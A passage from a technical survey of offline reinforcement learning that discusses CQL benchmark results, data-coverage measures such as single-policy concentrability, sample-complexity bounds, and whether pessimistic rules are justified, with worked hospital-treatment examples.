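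Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote a range of algorithms in a common style and compared them under fixed budgets of trial runs for choosing settings. ReBRAC had the best score at some budget on five of nine datasets, and IQL on four. They also combined components of the earlier methods in a single program, but left out CQL because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". Their CQL scored between 1 and 4 on expert data for three simulated robots, where imitation scored 93 or more and the 2020 paper had reported over 100 for CQL. The low scores may partly come from the rewritten code, since their version scored 8 on half-trained Hopper data and the one in *CORL* scored 59. On another Hopper dataset, however, their version was the best of ten methods, with 103.

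Recent papers contain less new evidence than they appear to. The competitors' scores in *UNIQ*, including CQL's, all come from *CORL*. In *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CQL beats IQL on five of eight simulated-robot datasets. But five of CQL's eight scores are identical to those in the 2020 paper, and the other three are identical to those Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2021. Kostrikov and colleagues noted that the 2020 scores came from an older version of the datasets, on which scores are generally lower.

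Results are mixed when researchers run CQL on new problems. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that learn from data on many related tasks. With every method at its default settings, CQL generally matched IQL and clearly beat it in two environments, while TD3+BC did worse than both.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares three methods for regulating the flow of goods in a warehouse. CQL improved estimated long-run value by 23 per cent over the existing controller, against about 10 per cent for BCQ and TD3+BC. However, CQL's average immediate reward was 114 per cent worse than the controller's, and ranged from 17 per cent better to 226 per cent worse across five seeds. The other two methods' average immediate rewards were within 3 per cent of the controller's. CQL's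 policy may accept lower rewards now for higher ones later, or the long-run estimate may be wrong, and these results don't show which.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call CQL over-pessimistic. They keep its two pushes but replace its one-step backup with one that follows recorded episodes over many steps. The values then converge to those of a mixture policy, which acts like the behaviour policy with probability λ and like the learned policy otherwise. For that mixture, the average push-down in a state is 1 − λ times D_CQL, so with λ = 0.5 the 1.78 of the two-action example becomes 0.89. Kim and Oh found that their method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL and worked over a wide range of α.

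## What must the data cover for pessimism to succeed?

The guarantees so far all depend on what the dataset contains. MOReL's bound on lost return is larger the sooner the optimal policy reaches an unknown state-action pair, and the bound for pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) is twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path. To turn such bounds into a required number of samples, theorists need a measure of how well a dataset covers a policy.

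### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Every policy has a visit distribution, which gives the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P( sₜ = s, aₜ = a )

Write d* for the optimal policy's visit distribution and dᵇ for the share of the dataset that each pair makes up. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by the single-policy concentrability coefficient:

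C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / dᵇ(s, a)

Both distributions sum to 1, so C* is at least 1. It equals 1 when the data exactly match the optimal policy's visit distribution, as data recorded from an expert would. It is infinite when the dataset lacks a state-action pair that the optimal policy visits. In that case, Steier notes, no algorithm can reliably improve its policy without further assumptions.

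Older theory required far more coverage. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, rank the usual assumptions by strength. The strongest is that the behaviour policy visits every reachable state-action pair with positive probability. Uniform concentrability, a classical condition that is nearly as demanding, requires the ratio used in C* to be bounded for every policy. The weakest is that the dataset covers whatever one optimal policy visits, which is the same as a finite C*.

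Suppose a hospital treats two infections with two drugs, and each case ends after one decision. Four in five patients have the common infection, which drug A treats better, and the rest have the rare one, which drug B treats better. The last column of the table gives the ratio for a policy that always chooses that row's drug for that row's infection.

| Infection and drug | Optimal policy's share | Share of the dataset | Ratio for the optimal policy | Ratio for a policy that uses this drug |
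|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, drug A | 0.80 | 0.799 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Common, drug B | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 800 |
| Rare, drug A | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Rare, drug B | 0.20 | 0.050 | 4 | 4 |

C* is 4, because drug B for the rare infection makes up 20 per cent of the optimal policy's decisions and 5 per cent of the data. The all-policy coefficient is 800, because the doctors almost never gave drug B for the common infection. If they had never done so, C* would still be 4, but the all-policy coefficient would be infinite and the older theory would offer no guarantee, although the doctors were right to avoid that treatment.

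Covering a single policy can still be demanding when decisions follow one another. Suppose a good outcome takes ten correct steps in a row, each possible only after the one before, and doctors take each correct step half the time. The optimal policy completes all ten steps in every episode, but the doctors do so in only one of every 1,024 episodes in the dataset, so C* is 1,024.

### Why one path is enough

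The older algorithms needed data about every policy because of the selection effect, which a valid penalty removes. A short calculation shows what is left. Suppose the penalty on a pair with n samples is c/√n. In a dataset of N samples, a pair appears about N · dᵇ times, and by the definition of C* this is at least N · d*/C*. So the penalty on any pair that the optimal policy visits is at most

c · √( C* / (N · d*) )

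Averaging this along the optimal policy's path means weighting each pair by d*, which gives c · √(C*/N) times the sum of √d*. The optimal policy needs only one action per state, so the sum has at most S terms, where S is the number of states, and it can't exceed √S. The loss is therefore at most

2c/(1 − γ) · √( S · C* / N )

Pairs off the path appear nowhere in this calculation, and the number of actions drops out too, except inside the logarithm in c.

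As with PEVI's guarantee, the learner can be compared with any policy, not just the optimal one. If the doctors never used the best drug but often used the second best, C* is infinite, but the learner still does nearly as well as a policy that gives the second best. So the data have to cover some good policy, and the guarantee is relative to the best policy they cover well.

Nobody can compute C* from a dataset, because C* depends on the unknown optimal policy. Steier suggests estimating proxies for coverage before deployment, such as the learned policy's density ratios, and withholding the policy if they look poor. This is sensible, though density ratios are hard to estimate in large state spaces.

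### A spectrum from imitation to full offline learning

Rashidinejad and colleagues introduced C* partly to connect two fields that had used different methods. Imitation learning works with expert data, where C* is 1, while ordinary offline reinforcement learning was built for data that cover all states and actions. Most real datasets fall between these two cases, and their owners don't know where.

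The theory is most complete for contextual bandits, which are one-step problems with several states, like the hospital with two infections. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the lower-confidence-bound rule loses at most about

√( S · (C* − 1) / N ) + S/N

on average, apart from constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, for any value of C*. With 100 states and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these losses:

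| C* | Loss with 10,000 samples | Loss with 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.0301 |

With expert data, the loss shrinks as 1/N, so a hundred times as many samples cuts it by a factor of 100. When C* is 2 or more, the loss shrinks as 1/√N, so the same increase cuts it by a factor of only about 10.

The S/N term comes from states in which the optimal action never appears in the record. This can happen even with expert data, because a rare state may not have come up yet. The square-root term comes from states where the learner has to use rewards to tell good recorded actions from bad ones. In a state where the optimal action appears at least ten times as often as all the others together, its penalty is so much smaller than theirs that the rule almost always picks it. When C* is close to 1, most states are like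 this. States with a more even mixture contain more data on actions the optimal policy never takes, so at most a fraction 10 · (C* − 1) of the patients can be in them. At C* = 1.01, that is 10 per cent.

Copying the doctors' most common choice would not be a substitute. For any C* between 1 and 2, there is a contextual bandit in which that rule keeps losing at least C* − 1, however large the record grows. The doctors may be right about most patients and still usually wrong about one group, and copying repeats the mistake forever. (With only one state, simple imitation can beat the lower-confidence-bound rule.)

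For sequential problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss of VI-LCB is at most about √( S · C* / ((1 − γ)⁵N) ) for any C*. If C* is within roughly 1/N of 1, the bound improves to S/((1 − γ)⁴N), the fast rate again. Between these two cases, the upper and lower bounds don't match, because the lower bound depends on C* − 1, as in the contextual bandit, while the upper bound depends on C*. They conjecture that the algorithm is optimal there too and confirm it for an example with three steps. The general proof is harder because the estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of later states. As a result, the algorithm may not pick the right action even if that action appears often in the data, and whether it does also depends on how much better the action is.

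A single algorithm can therefore get close to the fast rate when the data come from an expert, and fall back to the slower rate when they don't, without being told which kind of data it has. This is a worst-case result for tabular problems. With neural networks, plain imitation still matched or beat conservative Q-learning on some expert data.

### How many samples a table of states needs

The bound for VI-LCB had too many factors of 1/(1 − γ), which matter a great deal when γ is 0.99. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed two of them. They prove that a pessimistic version of value iteration comes within ε of the best return with high probability once the number of samples is about

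N ≈ S · C* / ( (1 − γ)³ · ε² )

up to constants and a logarithm. They also construct pairs of environments that no algorithm can reliably tell apart with fewer samples than this formula gives, again up to a constant. In at least one of the two, any algorithm misses the target with a probability of one in eight or more.

The improvement comes from two changes to the algorithm. Li and colleagues reuse the whole dataset in each round instead of splitting it across the roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). They also replace the Hoeffding penalty with a variance-based one, which removes another. Reusing the data makes the proof harder because the rounds are no longer independent.

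In an example with 100 states, C* = 4, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 100. The target is a return within ε = 2 of the best.

| Algorithm | Formula | Samples in the example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB in 2021 | S · C*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 1 trillion |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with reduced variance | S · C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) + S · C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε) | 20 billion |
| VI-LCB of Li and colleagues | S · C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 100 million |

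These figures ignore constants, which are enormous. With the explicit values that Li and colleagues give as sufficient for their proofs, and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires about 15 quadrillion samples, while the lower bound only rules out datasets smaller than about 4,000. The number needed in this example could be almost anywhere between the two. The formula is useful for comparing problems, since doubling C* doubles the data requirement and halving ε quadruples it, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide how many records to collect.

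The second row of the table also shows a burn-in cost. Pessimistic Q-learning matches the optimal formula only when its second term is small, which requires more than S · C*/(1 − γ)⁵ samples, or 4 trillion here. With that many samples, ε is already 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 100, an accuracy that few applications need. The result of Li and colleagues has no such minimum and holds for every ε up to the largest possible return. It also covers datasets too small to estimate the transition probabilities, so a planner can find a good policy without knowing how most of the environment works. For example, an environment with a million states and ten actions has 10 trillion transition probabilities, but the formula gives only 1 trillion samples for the same C*, γ and ε.

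Li and colleagues also replaced C* with a smaller number:

clipped C* = max over (s, a) of min( d*(s, a), 1/S ) / dᵇ(s, a)

Suppose there are 100 states, the dataset contains the right action in each state equally often, and the optimal policy spends 90 per cent of its time in one state. That state makes up 1 per cent of the data, so C* is 90. The clipped version caps the 0.9 at 0.01, which gives a coefficient of 1. The smaller number is the better guide, because a policy that returns to one state a thousand times needs only one good estimate of what happens there. All of Li and colleagues' bounds hold with the clipped coefficient. It can drop as low as about 1/S in extreme cases, but they caution that real data rarely have the structure this requires.

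Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, still present this bound as the optimal one. It is optimal for the hardest problems with a given C*, though, and any single problem may be easier. Because C* is a maximum, one pair that hardly matters can determine it. Yin and Wang instead add up the contributions of all the pairs the optimal policy visits, which gives a loss of about

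Σ d*(s, a) · √( Var / (n · dᵇ(s, a)) )

summed over the steps of an episode, where n is the number of episodes and Var is the variance of the reward plus the next state's optimal value. Suppose the hospital also sees a very rare illness, which accounts for one patient in 10,000, and the right treatment for it makes up one record in a million. This raises C* from 4 to 100, so a bound based on C* requires at least 25 times as many samples. If the variance is the same everywhere, the sum of Yin and Wang grows by about 6 per cent, and the data requirement by about 11 per cent.

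Their bound also shows that randomness in the environment is a large part of the difficulty. If every action has a fixed outcome, the variance is zero, so the main term vanishes and the loss shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Yin and Wang prove a nearly matching lower bound for each individual problem, which is stronger than a lower bound for only the worst problem.

### When there are too many states to count

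All of these bounds grow with S. If the state is a chest X-ray, S is enormous and almost every state in the record occurs only once. The learner then has to generalise, usually by choosing a Q-function from a fixed class, such as the functions a given neural network can represent.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a form of pessimism for this setting. For each candidate policy, it works as follows:

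1. Keep every function in the class that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation for that policy on the recorded data.
2. Among these, find the one that gives the policy the lowest value in the starting state.
3. Treat that value as the policy's worth.

The algorithm returns the policy with the highest worth.

Bellman-consistent pessimism is less conservative than subtracting a penalty at every state-action pair. Suppose a policy leads to state X half the time and to state Y otherwise, and two value functions fit the data. One assigns 10 to X and 0 to Y, and the other assigns 0 to X and 10 to Y. A pointwise lower bound takes the worst case for each state separately, so it values both states, and therefore the policy, at 0. But neither function assigns 0 to both states. The policy is worth 5 under either one, so Bellman-consistent pessimism values it at 5.

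Squared error alone doesn't show whether a function satisfies the Bellman equation, because the next state is random. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 100, with no reward or discounting. The correct Q-value is 50, which differs from every recorded outcome by 50, so its squared error is 2,500. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. Here that is also 2,500, so the difference for the correct function is zero.

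The subtraction works only if the function class contains the right comparison, so the guarantee depends on two assumptions about the class. Realisability means that, for every policy, the class contains a good approximation of the policy's true Q-values. Completeness means that applying the Bellman backup to any function in the class gives another function in the class, at least approximately. Without completeness, a wrong function can look consistent because the class contains no better function to compare it with.

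If both assumptions hold, then compared with any policy π that the data cover, the loss is of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C · log( |F| · |Π| / δ ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible return, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies under consideration, and C measures coverage. The number of states has disappeared. The size of the classes enters only through a logarithm, so even 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of function and policy contribute a factor of about 230 under the root.

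The coverage measure C is also weaker than C*. Xie and colleagues measure how large a function's Bellman error can be on the policy's pairs relative to its error on the data. Take again the drug that the record shows only at a low and a high dose, equally often, and suppose its effect is linear in the dose. For a policy that gives the middle dose, the ordinary ratio is infinite. But a linear function's error at the middle dose is the average of its errors at the other two, so its squared error there can't exceed the average of their squared errors. C is therefore at most 1.

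Where the data don't cover the policy at all, the bound gains a term that depends on how much the surviving functions disagree about the uncovered state-action pairs, and is zero if they agree. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues also improve on PEVI's data requirement by a factor of d, the number of features.

As stated, this algorithm can't be run on a large problem because it searches over every policy and, for each one, every function that fits. Xie and colleagues also give a version that can run, with a slightly weaker guarantee. It turns the cut-off on Bellman error into a penalty and improves the policy gradually, and it needs only a routine that minimises a loss over the function class. With a neural network, ordinary training replaces that routine and isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. One version of *OPRIDE* (2026), an algorithm that learns from people's preferences,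 is built on Bellman-consistent pessimism.

### Good coverage and a correct function class can still fail

Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging a function class can violate it. A class that contains only the correct Q-values is complete, since backing up those values returns them unchanged. Adding one incorrect function probably makes the class incomplete, because the backup of that function is a third function the class lacks. The class still contains the correct Q-values. In most of machine learning, a larger model makes the assumptions easier to satisfy, but here a larger network can represent the correct Q-values more closely and still violate the completeness that the guarantee requires.

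Several results show that realisability and good coverage are not enough. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) studied Q-values that are linear in d known features, with data that represent every direction of the feature space well. They showed that any algorithm may still need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the problem.

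Errors can grow at every backup. Suppose there are four features, the data contain state-action pairs in which only one feature is nonzero, covering each of the four, and the policy prefers an action with a value of 0.5 for every feature. If all four coefficients are too high by 0.01, the estimate for that action is too high by 4 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.02. If that estimate becomes the target for the previous time step, the error doubles again. After 20 steps it could exceed 10,000.

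This kind of coverage may be too weak, because data can contain every feature direction while lacking the states and actions that matter. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) interpret the result this way in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, citing a two-state example where the feature condition holds but even infinite data are not enough to identify the best policy. They therefore asked what happens under the strong, traditional condition that the data cover every policy. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang had conjectured in 2019 that this condition and realisability were still not enough.

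Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture. In their problems, the all-policy coefficient is at most 16, there are two actions, and the class contains only two functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Yet any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 samples for a million states but 10²⁰ for 10⁶⁰ states, which is a modest number of states for images.

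The difficulty comes from data about states that no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. An agent that explores would never meet these states, but a fixed dataset can include them alongside reachable ones. There are so many states that the learner hardly ever sees the same one twice, so it can't tell the useless records from those relevant to its own future. The result holds even for problems with three steps.

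A real record comes from real policies, so it can't contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for records without them. It requires the number of samples to exceed the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the all-policy coefficient. This requirement is weaker than the first theorem's. The second quantity is only 4 when C is 64, but about a million when C is 640. The theorem therefore requires few samples when a record covers everything very evenly, though most records don't.

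Both theorems apply to every algorithm, so they do not reveal a flaw in pessimism. They show that a guarantee needs something beyond coverage and a correct function class. Adding completeness is enough, as in the theorem of Xie and colleagues. Realisability alone is also enough under a coverage condition even stronger than the all-policy one. Steier notes that practitioners can rarely check completeness, and proposes a rough test for linear models, in which they fit value functions and check whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the length of the problem. If the errors grow, the features are inadequate. It is still largely unknown how badly pessimistic methods fail when the assumptions are only roughly true.

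### One run of data, or one label per episode

The bounds for C* also assume independent samples, but a record is often one long run in which each state depends on the last. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle a single run from an unknown behaviour policy when the goal is the highest long-run average reward. For each policy, they compute the worst average reward over all environments close enough to the record, using a measure of closeness from the theory of rare events. They prove that any higher estimate would have too large a chance of exceeding the policy's true average reward. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly. Their approximate method can take time exponential in the numbers of states and actions, although it worked well in their experiments.

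Most theory also assumes a reward after every action, but a hospital, for example, may record only whether the patient recovered. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies data with one label per episode, where the label equals the total reward on average. Its algorithm, OPAC, estimates rewards for each step that add up to the labels, while looking for a pessimistic value function consistent with those rewards. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher pessimistic values, and repeats.

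OPAC needs about H⁴ · C/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps and C is the same kind of ratio as C*. A lower bound of order H⁴/ε² shows that no algorithm can avoid the fourth power. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε². For 100 steps and a target of 10 out of a possible 100, the formulas give a million episodes and 10,000 episodes respectively, ignoring constants. The extra factor of H comes from receiving one number per episode instead of a reward at each step. Poor coverage and unknown transitions can't explain it, because the hard example has deterministic transitions, one state per step, two actions and a ratio of at most 2. If people only say which of two episodes they prefer, the requirement is about the same, apart from constants that depend on how reliable the comparisons are.

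Offline learning can require far more data when the goal isn't a sum of rewards over steps. Ren and Xie show that when an episode succeeds only if every step is right, as in a mathematical proof, any algorithm may need a number of episodes that grows like 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. By their bound, 30 steps can require about 270 million episodes before the loss falls below 1/8.

The ratio in this example is still at most 2. In the treatment with ten correct steps, C* was 1,024 because a patient who missed a step ended up in a different state. Here there is only one state per step, whether or not the agent has already failed. At each step, the record contains the right action about half the time, so each state-action pair is well covered. But the label is informative only for episodes in which every action is right, and the record contains almost none of those. Ren and Xie identify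 a class of goals between a plain sum and all-or-nothing success for which the number of episodes needed stays manageable. That number depends on how much information about the individual steps the final label preserves.

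## Is pessimism the only defensible rule?

The guarantees for pessimistic methods are strongest when the dataset covers a good policy. Without that assumption, the case for pessimism over other rules is much weaker. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules on bandits and proves that all three have the same worst-case loss, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

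### One formula for three rules

Their analysis takes the number of recorded samples of each arm, nᵢ, as given. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and single rewards vary around them with a standard deviation of at most 1. A rule gives each arm an index and picks the arm with the highest:

index(i) = μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ

Here μ̂ᵢ is the arm's observed average, and α is the weight given to uncertainty. Let β = √(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of arms and δ is a small probability of error. Setting α = −β gives the LCB rule, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and α = β gives the optimistic upper confidence bound (UCB) rule.

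Theorem 1 shows that every rule loses at least a constant times 1/√n_min on some problem with the given sample counts, where n_min is the number of samples of the least-sampled arm. The data leave that arm's average uncertain by about 1/√n_min, so they look much the same whether the arm is slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and any rule will get one of the two cases wrong.

Theorem 2 shows that every α between −β and β comes close to this limit, with a loss of at most

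12 · √( log(k/δ) / n_min )

With high probability, every observed average is within β/√n_min of its true mean, and the adjustment changes each index by at most the same amount. Each index is therefore off by at most 2β/√n_min, so the rule can choose a worse arm only if that arm's true mean is within 4β/√n_min of the best arm's. This argument holds for either sign of α, even if α differs between arms.

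It is only loosely true that the rules have the same worst-case loss. With two arms and at least 10,000 samples of each, the upper bound is about 0.21, while the proof of the lower bound shows only that the loss is at least about 0.0008. The rules' worst-case losses could differ a good deal and still fall between those figures.

### Reversing the two-drug example

This result is compatible with Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof that the greedy rule can fail on problems where LCB does well, because the two results cover different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the best arm makes up at least 91 per cent of the samples. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of samples from each arm but not which arm is best, so the best arm may have few samples.

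In the two-drug example, the record contains 1,000 patients on drug A, which works for 60 per cent of patients, and one on drug B, which works for 40 per cent. In the reversed example, B works for 80 per cent and the counts are the same. The table gives the average number of recoveries lost per patient.

| Rule | B works for 40% | B works for 80% | Worst case over all rates for B |
|---|---|---|---|
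| Lower bound | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Greedy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Upper bound | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

The lower-bound rule always picks A and the upper-bound rule always picks B, so each loses nothing in one case and 0.2 in the other.

Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee for LCB holds whichever drug is better, but it is useful only when A is. Their bound is about √(C*/N), where N is the number of samples and C* is larger when the data cover the best choice less well. When A is better, C* is about 1.001 and the bound is 0.03. When B is better, C* is 1,001 and the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

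The greedy rule has the smallest worst-case loss in the table because there is only one neglected drug. If the record contained 1,000 neglected drugs, each tried on one patient and each effective for 40 per cent of patients, some of those 1,000 patients would almost certainly have recovered. The greedy rule would then pick one of the neglected drugs and lose 0.2, just like the optimistic rule.

The proof that the greedy rule fails depends on this effect. For N samples, Rashidinejad and colleagues use N³ arms, or 125 million arms for 500 samples. The best arm always gives the same reward, and each of the others gives a slightly larger reward half the time and nothing otherwise. About 20 or more of the 500 samples nearly always come from the other arms, almost always a different arm each time, and one lucky sample is enough to mislead the rule. Two arms can't produce the claimed loss of nearly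 0.3, although the conference version of the paper words the result as if they could. If a neglected arm gives a reward of 1 with probability p and the better arm always gives r, a single sample from the neglected arm misleads the rule with probability p, so the average loss is p(r − p), which is never more than 0.25.

### Which records favour which rule

Xiao and colleagues also derived a separate bound for each rule. LCB does well if the record contains many samples of at least one good arm. UCB does well if the record contains many samples of every arm worse than some good arm, because it can then eliminate those arms. The bound for the greedy rule is small only when both conditions hold. LCB therefore suits a hospital with long experience of one good drug, and UCB suits one that has thoroughly tested all the bad drugs but none of the good ones.

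Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 arms, whose average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ran each rule 500 times on each problem. LCB lost less reward than the other rules when 30 per cent of the samples came from the best arm, and also when 30 per cent came from the tenth-best arm. UCB lost less than the others when only one sample in 10,000 came from the best arm, and also when the ten best arms were all very rare in the data.

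With two arms and unequal sample counts, LCB and UCB were each best on half the problems. When Xiao and colleagues sampled a random quarter or half of the arms well, the share of problems on which LCB beat both other rules quickly approached 100 per cent as the number of arms grew.

A counting argument explains why. Suppose there are ten arms, and the dataset has a great many samples of five of them and one sample of each of the others. There are 252 ways to choose the five well-sampled arms. UCB has the better bound only if the well-sampled arms are the five worst, so LCB has the better bound in the other 251 cases, or 99.6 per cent.

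The argument compares bounds rather than actual losses, and it treats every choice of well-sampled arms as equally likely. Real records aren't random in this way. Doctors with any skill at choosing drugs will tend to give the good ones more often, which helps LCB further. A log made up mainly of failed treatments would hurt it.

### No rule is best on every problem

When an agent learns by acting, some bandit algorithms come close to the best long-run performance that any reasonably adaptive algorithm can achieve on each individual problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can do this, even with two arms.

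Suppose two arms have equal counts, and the true difference between them is four times the standard error of the estimated difference. The greedy rule picks the wrong arm in about one dataset in 32,000, whichever arm is better. A rule that favours the first arm by one standard error picks wrongly in about one dataset in 3.5 million if the first arm is better, and one in 740 if the second is. When the first arm is better, the greedy rule's expected loss is therefore about 110 times the biased rule's. This ratio grows without limit as data accumulate, and every rule has some problem on which it compares this badly with another reasonable rule. The losses are tiny here, so the theorem shows the lack of a common standard for comparing rules more than it shows any harm in practice.

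Xiao and colleagues then look for a standard that does single out pessimism. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. By this weighted criterion, LCB is optimal up to a factor of about the square root of log n, where n is the total number of samples. The weighted loss of the greedy and optimistic rules can be larger by any factor.

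Like pessimistic value iteration, LCB with valid penalties loses at most twice the penalty on the best arm, so it loses little whenever that arm is easy to evaluate.

In the two-drug example, the observed recovery rate for A is typically off by about 0.01. If A is the better drug, the optimistic rule's loss of 0.2 is more than ten times that error. If B is better and works for 80 per cent of patients, its observed rate is off by 0.32 on average, so LCB's loss of 0.2 is smaller than the average error. Whether to weight losses relative to these errors is a value judgement. A patient who misses the better drug is just as ill even if that drug was hard to evaluate. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as a characterisation of pessimism, and conclude that pessimism helps when the data are good enough to predict the best arm's value.

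### When copying beats a lower bound

Even when the data do cover the best arm, LCB isn't always the best choice. If C* is below 2 in a bandit, the best arm makes up more than half of the expected data. A rule that ignores rewards and picks the most common arm then goes wrong only if that arm happens to make up half the record or less. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the chance of this is at most

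exp( −N · KL(½ ‖ 1/C*) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. It applies here to a coin that comes up heads half the time and one that does so with probability 1/C*. For C* = 1.5, meaning that the best arm makes up two-thirds of the expected data, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Samples | Most common arm | Lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms |
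|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.04 |

If C* is above 2, the most common arm in the dataset may be bad, so a rule that picks it can fail completely, no matter how large the dataset is. LCB's guarantee still holds.

A setting of LCB that works well in one of these situations can work poorly in the other. The penalty is √(L/n), where L sets its strength. As L grows very large, LCB copies the most common arm, and as L approaches 0, it becomes the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that an exponentially small loss at C* = 1.5 requires L to grow as a power of N. But on a problem with C* = 6, the loss is at least a constant times √(L/N), so a larger L raises the minimum loss.

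If a dataset has 10,000 samples, one-sixth of them from the better arm, the theory's L is about 5.3 and the better arm's penalty exceeds the other arm's by 0.03. With L = 1,000, the difference is 0.43, so the rule would reject an arm that was better by 0.4, even with over 1,600 samples of it.

This limit concerns rates of convergence. For the usual L, the lower bound on LCB's loss at C* = 1.5 is very small, so it doesn't show that LCB does badly there. The conflict also disappears in contextual bandits with two or more states, where LCB has the best possible worst-case rate for every C*.

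### Average loss and a trusted prior

Worst-case comparisons treat every possible problem as equally relevant. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the problems that might be the real one, and updates it on the record to get a posterior. The average loss from picking arm a is then

E[ μ* | data ] − E[ μₐ | data ]

where μ* is the reward of the best arm and μₐ that of arm a. The first term is the same for every arm, so the choice that minimises the average loss is the arm with the highest posterior mean. There is no separate penalty for uncertainty.

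In the two-drug example, suppose the hospital considers every recovery rate for drug B equally likely before seeing the record. If B's one patient recovers, the posterior mean is 2/3, which beats A's 0.6, and if the patient doesn't recover, it is 1/3. The hospital should therefore follow the greedy rule, which loses an average of 0.047 recoveries per patient, compared with 0.08 for always picking A, as LCB does, and 0.18 for always picking B.

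A different prior gives a different rule. Suppose experience with similar drugs counts as much as data from ten imaginary patients on B, of whom four recovered and six did not. Even if the real patient recovers, B's posterior mean is only 5/11, or 0.45, so the hospital picks A, as LCB would. If eight of the ten imaginary patients had recovered, B's posterior mean would be 0.73 even after its real patient failed to recover, and the hospital would pick B, as the optimistic rule would.

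A good prior also removes the selection effect. With 1,000 neglected drugs and the sceptical prior, every drug whose one patient recovered has the same posterior mean of 0.45, and none of them beats A. But the record has almost no data on neglected drugs, so the hospital can't use it to find out whether the prior is wrong about them. A hospital with a poor prior may do worse than one that used LCB.

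Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, uses a prior to make up for missing data in systems such as online recommendation, which may choose among a million actions. Actions share hidden factors, so data on one action is evidence about similar ones. The loss, averaged over the prior, shrinks as 1/√n for n logged decisions, even if the log doesn't contain every action in every context. The thesis also includes a pessimistic method that learns by reweighting logged decisions, so the two approaches aren't mutually exclusive.

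### Are neglected policies usually bad?

The strongest practical argument for pessimism is a claim about which problems are common. Buckman and colleagues make it in a study of what they call fixed-dataset policy optimisation, their name for offline reinforcement learning. They begin with a general inequality about choosing the option with the highest estimate. If f(x) is the true value of option x, f̂(x) is its estimate and x* is the best option, then

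loss ≤ min over x of ( f(x*) − f̂(x) ) + max over x of ( f̂(x) − f(x) )

The left-hand term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that isn't too low, whereas the right-hand term is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Overestimates are therefore more dangerous than underestimates, and pessimism makes overestimates less likely and underestimates more likely.

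For a penalty of strength η, between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss is at most (1 + η) times the uncertainty about the best policy's value, plus (1 − η) times the uncertainty about the least certain policy. If these uncertainties are 0.05 and 1, the bound is 1.05 without a penalty and 0.10 with the full penalty (η = 1). The penalty has to differ between policies, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate would leave the choice of policy unchanged.

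This is a worst-case bound, and Buckman and colleagues accept that it won't be tight everywhere. They argue that it will be close to the truth in most real tasks, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the dataset is too small to evaluate most policies well. A planner without a penalty will therefore overestimate some policies and choose one of them, probably a bad one.

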